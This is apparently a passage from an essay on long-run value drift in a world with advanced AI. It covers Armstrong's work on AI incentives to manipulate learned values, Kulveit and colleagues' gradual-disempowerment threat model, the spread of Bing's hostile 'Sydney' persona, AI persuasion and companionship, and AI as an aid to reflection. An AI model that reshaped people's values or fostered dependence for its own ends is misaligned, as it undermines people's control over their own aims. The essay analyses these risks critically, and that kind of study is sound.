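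Values stay much closer to their starting point if something pulls them back. If they also return 5% of the way there each year, the typical distance levels off at about 3.2 units, and the people who began the process would still recognise what they cared about. Biological needs have probably provided such a pull, but gene editing could weaken it and pass the change on to later generations.

Pollak's smoker also welcomed every step, but better information might have saved him. The people in this argument could fully understand each change and still end up in a future their ancestors would hate.

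The ancestors would hate this future, but that doesn't prove anything has gone wrong. Many people in 1300 would have been appalled by religious freedom. To conclude that drift in values is bad, we also have to believe that most of the values people could end up with are worse than the ones they started with. This is plausible if the changes are random, because nothing would steer them towards anything worthwhile, but less plausible if people change their values for reasons.

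### Would a capable AI prevent this?

One reply is that an AI clever enough to cause the problem would also be clever enough to foresee it. It would know that people can't describe in detail what they want, and wouldn't simply obey their latest wishes. At the least, it could do some uncontroversial good, such as curing diseases, and then switch itself off.

Foreseeing how people's values will change helps only if the AI knows whose values should decide which changes to allow. Suppose it serves the people alive at the time, and they want the next change. If it refuses, it favors their ancestors' values over their own and starts to freeze their values. If it agrees, their values keep drifting.

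The reply is stronger at the beginning of the process. Many people today would dislike the prospect of their descendants' values changing at random, and that dislike is itself a current preference. An AI that serves people now could therefore help them design limits on such changes before the changes begin. They would still have to decide how strict to make the limits, and none of the eight rules that Carroll and colleagues compared offers a neutral way to decide.

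Technical work can remove one cause of the problem, which is an AI's incentive to manipulate the values it learns from people. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) finds that this incentive can be fully removed in systems that assign probabilities to different possible goals. Such a system would gain nothing by making people easier to please, but it could still change them as a side effect, as the clickbait recommender did.

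A different reply distinguishes learning from changes in basic aims. Someone who cares about animals that can suffer may stop eating octopus after reading that octopuses feel pain. She has changed her mind about octopuses, but her basic aim is the same. According to this reply, such changes are welcome, but nobody has a good reason to want their basic aims to change. An AI could therefore protect people's basic aims and let everything else develop.

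The distinction works well for the octopus, but people sometimes want new basic aims. A religious believer may want to love God more. Daniel, in Ammann's example, came to love jazz without deducing its value from anything he already cared about. If his new love counts as a change in basic aims, the rule would have prevented it. If it counts as learning that jazz is good, almost any change could count as learning, including the one that made Bob a conspiracy theorist.

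It can also be hard to tell which aims are basic. People already pay for drugs that weaken their hunger because it gets in the way of being healthy or slim, even though hunger makes them want to eat for its own sake. An AI asked to protect their basic aims would have to decide whether to protect their desire to eat or their desire to be healthy or slim.

Both replies give reasons to think that people could avoid endless wandering if they planned for it, but neither shows that they would do so by default. For now, most of the technologies in the argument are hypothetical or crude. AI persuasion is the main exception, but in the longest follow-up described earlier, most of its effect on opinions had disappeared within ten months, so people still tend to return to their earlier views, at least after a few conversations.

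### Culture that no longer depends on people

People could also lose control of their values without any single AI system steering those values. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen through many small decisions to let AI do what people used to do, each sensible on its own.

One can think of ideas, customs and works of art as competing to spread, somewhat as organisms do. Some spread because they help people, others because they exploit people's weaknesses. Until now, all of them have needed humans to adopt them and pass them on. This limited the damage that harmful ones could do, because a way of life that ruined its community tended to disappear with it.

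AI can now write stories, recommend them and summarise them for other AI systems, so culture could begin to favour whatever AI can easily process and repeat, whether or not it is good for people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users shared conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this material entered the training data for later models. Some models from other companies could then imitate this personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI could easily reproduce it.

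Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to speed up cultural change. Societies took decades to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive games. If AI can invent and test new ways of holding people's attention much faster than that, people may not have time to learn to resist them.

Individuals would still have good reasons to take part. Few people have friends with unlimited patience and affection, and AI can supply something like both. People who avoided AI would also miss out on much conversation and entertainment once most of it passed through AI.

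In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, human culture flourishes but loses its influence. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have used modern technology to produce more elaborate art and build stronger ties with each other, but remain marginal in the states where they live. In such a future, people might have more entertainment, advice and company than ever. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this is not obviously bad in itself, but they object that people would be much less able to change course if their culture began to harm them.

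This is the possibility that easygoing liberalism addresses least well. An outside observer might not be able to tell this world from common-sense utopia, because everybody in it would be free to choose and content with their choices. The difference would become clear only if people tried to take their culture in a new direction.

In absolute disempowerment, culture develops in ways that people can't follow or that work against them. People may also stop getting what they want at all. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and most of consumers' money comes from work. If AI does the work and nothing replaces people's wages, companies will have less reason to supply what people want. AI would then have to meet everyone's wants for some reason other than profit.

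Kulveit and colleagues face this measurement problem too. They call a social system aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. By that definition, a culture that taught people to enjoy having no influence would be perfectly aligned. They acknowledge in a footnote that culture shapes preferences, but reply that we can still study how different cultures affect people's welfare. That seems right, but it means giving up preference satisfaction as the final test.

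### Will people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one treat society as a passive victim. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback loops that make the situation worse, but very few that correct it. People have fought disruptive technologies, from the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

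The court case against Meta and Google and the European proposals on addictive design support this objection, since both are attempts to correct a problem after people noticed it. Differences between countries would also help people notice, because if one society kept more of its social life away from AI, people elsewhere could see what they had given up.

But the machine-breakers knew they were losing their livelihoods, whereas people whose wants have changed to fit what they receive have less to protest about. In the trial of warm and cold chatbots, a month with a warm version made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Jedlička expects AI relationships to produce attachment in some people and a backlash in others. Resistance is therefore most likely where AI takes away something people still want, such as a job, and least likely where it has changed what they want.

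### Reasons for optimism

Abundance might weaken the commercial motive for exploiting people's attention. Advertising helps pay for free chatbots today. If chatbots became extremely cheap to run, companies could offer them without advertising, and people could afford assistants that served only their users. Forethought's companion essay considers a related argument that as people become vastly richer, they value additional luxury less and less, so even a weak wish to do good could come to guide most of their spending.

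The essay also gives reasons for caution. It estimates that the world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, only around 6% of what their wealth could earn. Some wants also have no limit, particularly the desire to have more than a rival. People will probably still compete for attention, because a day has 24 hours however rich a society becomes. Abundance would remove the financial motive for shaping people's wants, but someone who no longer needed money might still do it to gain votes, followers or converts.

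Another reason for optimism is that people's basic needs, and some of their tastes, have been very stable. If this continues, AI will have to serve wants much like ours. But people can meet the same need in different ways, and their broader values have shifted with the economy. The companion essay cites the World Values Survey, which finds that as societies industrialise and then become knowledge economies, people generally move away from traditional values and towards self-expression. This may be because liberal societies do better economically. If so, the trend might not survive if human work lost its economic value.

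### AI as an aid to reflection

The most hopeful possibility is that AI helps people work out what they really want. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, 2026) presents a prototype called CONSIDER, which, unlike a flattering chatbot, confronts users with an opposing opinion written by a language model. The idea comes from John Stuart Mill, who thought that people understand their own views better when they have to answer someone who disagrees.

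Forethought's *Angel-on-the-shoulder AI tools* proposes assistants that help people handle difficult situations in ways they will feel good about later. Nora could use one to remind her at nine in the evening of what she decided on Sunday. But a tool that aims for her later approval could also succeed by changing what she approves of. It would be safer to judge the tool partly by wishes she wrote down in advance.

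Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, goes much further, arguing that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response. The systems would first have to be aligned, coherent and well tested. Handing decisions to such systems would avoid freezing today's values, but the worry that values will wander would then apply to the AI systems as well as to people.

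Stefan Torges, writing for Forethought (2026), argues that AI can't do all of this reflection for us. He distinguishes *learning* (gaining more accurate beliefs) from *becoming* (changing what we value). AI can speed up learning enormously. But suppose it simulates a wiser version of you and reports that, after enough thought, you would want to fill the world with a particular kind of crystal. That report wouldn't make you want the crystals, because only the experience of reaching that view yourself could change what you value.

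Torges argues that handing the decision to an AI doesn't avoid the difficulty, because you would still have to choose between an AI that serves your present values and one that serves the values you might reach. He thinks AI should act more like a mentor than an oracle, and that role makes reflection slow. In 2018 MacAskill imagined humanity debating its future for perhaps 10,000 years. Some people now think AI could reduce this to months, but Torges thinks that would require people to give up most of their own part in the debate.

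A mentor can mislead people too. Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are too easily manipulated, by flattery and plausible-sounding philosophy among other things, to be a safe standard for powerful AI to follow. More time to think would not fix this by itself. Dai hopes that people have somehow made moral progress over very long periods, and might continue to do so if nobody gains the power to derail it. In a reply, the philosopher Toby Ord largely agrees, and describes moral progress as messy, involving philosophy, politics, religion and civil society.

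If Ord is right, AI is more likely to help reflection by adding to arguments between people than by replacing them. Researchers could begin to test this now by randomly assigning people who start with similar values to AI advisers from different companies, then comparing their views after a year. If people's conclusions mostly matched those of their adviser, the advisers would be persuading them rather than helping them reflect. A control group who discussed the same questions only with other people would show how much of the change came from AI.
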